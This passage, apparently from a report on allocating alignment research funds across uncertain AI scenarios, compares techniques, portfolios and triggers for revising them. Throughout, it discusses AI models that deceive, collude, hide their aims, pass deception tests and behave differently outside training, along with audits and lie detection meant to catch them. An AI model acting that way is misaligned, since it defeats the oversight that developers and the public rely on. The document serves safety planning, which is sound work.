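Spillover is harder to estimate than to allow for. According to *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), foundations, governments and labs fund alignment projects without measuring how much each one also advances capabilities, and no accepted test exists for whether a piece of interpretability work mainly helps safety. Across 12 variants of Gan's model of safety compute, spillover caused a regret of 7.2 to 10.7 points, while regret without it never exceeded 1.13.

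Until someone measures spillover, a funder can draw up the table twice, once with spillover and once without. Grants that belong in the portfolio only when spillover is left out should wait, or should come with limits on what the researchers publish.

### Agendas that fail together

Ten safeguards that each have a 10 percent chance of failing will all fail once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10 percent of the time if the same conditions defeat all ten. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) uses this comparison to argue that funders should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that has the same weaknesses as all the others.

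One study compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as early deception, collusion between AI systems and sudden jumps in capability. The cheapest techniques (training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using weaker models to supervise stronger ones) shared almost all their weaknesses.

Representation engineering, a form of interpretability that finds and alters the internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty, is better paired with debate between AI systems, a form of scalable oversight. Early deception could defeat representation engineering and collusion could defeat debate, but neither problem could defeat both. Both techniques would fail if models learned to behave well in training and then behaved differently elsewhere. That would also defeat every other technique on the list except Scientist AI, a design for a system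 that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it is entirely theoretical. Their summary table contradicts their text in one place. In the table, they treat the technique of iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception and collusion, but in the text they do not rule out that vulnerability. Their approach is more useful than any single entry in the table.

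If all three agendas in the example depend on good behaviour carrying over from training, every payoff falls to zero when it does not carry over. No division of the budget among the three can then guarantee a payoff above zero, so the funder needs a fourth agenda that does not depend on this assumption.

The robust portfolios rely heavily on AI-run research, so it deserves a separate check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure. If AI-run research removed 2 points in S3 instead of 7, the 21/25/54 portfolio would guarantee only 2.0 points.

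### What learning is worth

Some money should go to finding out which scenario is true. The table shows the best results a funder can get if they learn something before spending the budget. The results in the two columns require different portfolios.

| What the funder learns | Best expected value | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.4 | 4.73 |
| Whether S2 is true | 7.9 | 5.15 |
| Whether S3 is true | 7.6 | 6.73 |
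| Which scenario is true | 9.1 | 7 |

Full knowledge is worth 2.7 points in expectation, so a funder could spend up to 30 percent of the budget on it without ending up worse off. Of the two partial answers, learning whether models hide bad aims is worth more to a funder who maximises expected value, while learning whether takeoff will be fast is worth more to one who wants the best guarantee.

A test that detects S2 in 80 percent of the cases where it holds, and wrongly reports it in 10 percent of the others, raises the expected value by 0.9 points, compared with 1.5 for a test that makes no mistakes. If it detects S2 in only 30 percent of cases, it adds 0.2. Low detection rates are a serious limitation for tests of deception, since a model that hides its aims has a reason to pass.

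Several recent projects could help distinguish S1 from S2. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes alignment audits, which test whether a model has objectives its developers did not intend. Arb Research's list of 2025 studies includes one that evaluates lie detection on a varied set of dishonest models and another that examines why deception detectors are hard to evaluate. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a national or international project track reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), deception and jailbreaks. Fixes that keep working as models grow would be evidence that alignment is relatively easy.

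The most relevant evidence about takeoff speed is how much AI research is done by AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* and the figures Anthropic released in September 2026 both cover this. Sarma and colleagues regard it as the most direct evidence available, but caution that more automation may be needed just to keep progress at its present pace.

A study is worth nothing to this decision if its results arrive after a funder has committed the money to five-year grants, or if no plausible result would change the portfolio. Before paying for a study, the funder should write down what they would do after each possible result.

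### Lasting investments and triggers

Sarma and colleagues distinguish investments that are useful whenever advanced AI arrives from strategies that make sense only on a particular timeline. The first group includes technical expertise, the capacity to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking trends, and forums for international coordination. They add safety research for labs and better forecasting and measurement for research funders. The second group includes strict near-term safety requirements, which make sense if advanced AI will arrive soon, and waiting to see how AI affects jobs, which makes sense if it will arrive later.

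The distinction is useful, but "whenever" is too strong. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of these preparations would not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines. Funding a new evaluation institute that needs four years to hire its staff is a bet on a later takeoff. Funders should ask when each supposedly lasting investment will first be useful.

Spending that depends on AI timelines needs a date or event that triggers a review. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise any plan that assumes long timelines if AI systems complete several-week software projects on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research. Leading research may not be the same as automating it, but the share of research that Claude leads at Anthropic rose so fast in 2026 that a funder who adopts the 50 percent trigger should already have a revised portfolio in draft.

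They also warn against tying automatic responses to such triggers. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy much. People argue about whether a system has crossed a threshold, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. Mengesha adds that without steady funding and disciplined data collection, an indicator meant to be monitored continuously ends up being checked only occasionally and no longer provides any warning.

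A funder can work out when to revise a portfolio by finding the probabilities at which the best choice changes. Suppose the funder holds the 44/9/47 portfolio, and the probabilities of S1 and S2 keep the same ratio. If news raises the probability of S3 from 20 to 40 percent, the funder should keep this portfolio, because it still has the highest expected value among those that guarantee 4 points. Above about 44 percent, the best choice becomes 12/15/73, so the useful trigger for revision is evidence that would convince the funder S3 is about that likely. Someone who maximises expected value with linear payoffs would move everything from oversight to AI-run research at almost the same point.

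Sarma and colleagues warn that the argument for preparing for an early arrival, that being unprepared would be worse than preparing too soon, can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending, since someone can always point to a possible catastrophe. Proposals for precautions, including more spending on S3, should therefore state how much expected reduction they give up. At the original probabilities, the 44/9/47 portfolio removes 5.1 points in expectation, 1.3 fewer than oversight alone.

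### What the main agendas depend on

A funder without a payoff table can still sort agendas by the conditions each one needs. The ratings below are judgements, informed by Dung and Mai's analysis and the assumptions Arb Research lists.

| Agenda | Years before it is useful | Access to frontier models | Visible faults | Trustworthy AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human or AI feedback | few | essential | essential | no |
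| Debate | several | essential | helpful | no |
| Interpretability | few for simple tools, many for a full account | essential | no | no |
| Audits for hidden aims | few | essential | helpful | no |
| AI-run alignment research | few | essential | helpful | essential |
| Scientist AI | many | no | no | no |

Reading down the columns can reveal a weakness that would not appear in any single grant application. Nearly everything on this list needs access to frontier models. If an outside funder's grantees all rely on two or three companies to grant that access, the funder could lose most of its portfolio after one policy change, even if the research agendas are quite different.

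Most of the agendas that could be ready soonest assume that faults will be visible or that the AIs doing research will be trustworthy, and agendas that need neither assumption tend to take longer. A portfolio of only quick agendas is safe against an early takeoff but exposed to deception. Using AI to do the research might shorten the slow agendas, but they would then also depend on that AI being trustworthy.

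### Labs, large funders and small funders

A lab has the models, the compute and the earliest view of how fast AI is automating research, so it should do the work that outsiders cannot. Examples include auditing unreleased models and testing debate inside a real training process, which Dung and Mai say nobody has yet demonstrated in a highly capable general system. A lab can also redirect compute faster than a foundation can end a grant, so it can keep more of its budget uncommitted and respond to triggers.

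Gan's analysis favours spending safety compute early in the takeoff, because knowledge gained then protects everything that follows. In the same analysis, if capability research takes more than about 64 percent of a lab's compute, the lab gives up less by slowing that research to free compute for safety than by serving customers less. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share could still be below 64 percent.

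A large funder, such as a government or a major foundation, can fund research that companies neglect. Dung and Mai argue that companies will probably not pay for approaches such as Scientist AI, because the resulting systems would be less capable for the foreseeable future and a company that built them would fall behind. Public programmes do not face the same pressure. A large funder also has more reason than a small one to pay for information. A good test for hidden aims, for example, would improve everyone's portfolio, and a funder with a large share of the field would capture enough of that benefit to justify the cost.

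Governments can change the probabilities of the scenarios as well as the payoffs. Vilkkumaa and colleagues built their model for cases where actions change these probabilities. Suppose that without any of this research, the chance of catastrophe is 60 percent in S3 and 30 percent in S1. Moving ten percentage points of probability from S3 to S1, perhaps through an agreement to slow down, would lower the overall chance of catastrophe by 3 points even without the research. The payoff table includes only what research achieves within each scenario, so a government that used the table alone would undervalue the agreement.

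A small funder should usually put its whole budget into one agenda. If the rest of the field has spent everything on oversight, a newcomer with up to three-quarters as much money improves the worst-case outcome most by giving all of it to AI-run research. Splitting a small grant also risks leaving every team too small to do useful work. Small funders gain little from paying for their own forecasts or tests, which cost them as much as they would cost a government but bring less benefit when there is less money to allocate. They can instead use public results, pick one neglected agenda that they understand well, and check that a larger funder would not have paid for it anyway.

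### Where expected value should still decide

Expected value should break ties between portfolios that meet the requirement whatever the probabilities are. It should also settle the choice between two interpretability projects, where most decision rules would agree and an estimate of which team will achieve more is enough. It also suits short-term decisions based on forecasts whose track record has been checked, such as how much compute to buy for next year's experiments.

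Smoothly diminishing returns reduce the conflict between the rules, as the square-root example showed. Similarly, *Climate change and optimal energy technology R&D policy* finds that, for a given budget, the best mix of energy technologies is highly diversified and holds up well under different assumptions about the risk of climate damage. A large funder should calculate the expected-value portfolio first and check whether it meets the requirement before paying for extra protection.

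With linear payoffs, the protection can lower expected value. If the probabilities of S1 and S2 keep the same ratio, the 44/9/47 portfolio has a higher expected value than oversight alone only when the probability of S3 is above about 44 percent. Treating every takeoff speed as equally likely puts that probability at 56 percent, and the portfolio then gains 0.6 points over oversight. Treating every duration as equally likely puts it at 11 percent, and the portfolio loses 1.8 points. A funder with good evidence that S3 is unlikely should fund only oversight. Without such evidence, they should choose the portfolio only if they would accept an expected loss of 1.8 points to avoid having just one point of protection in a fast takeoff.
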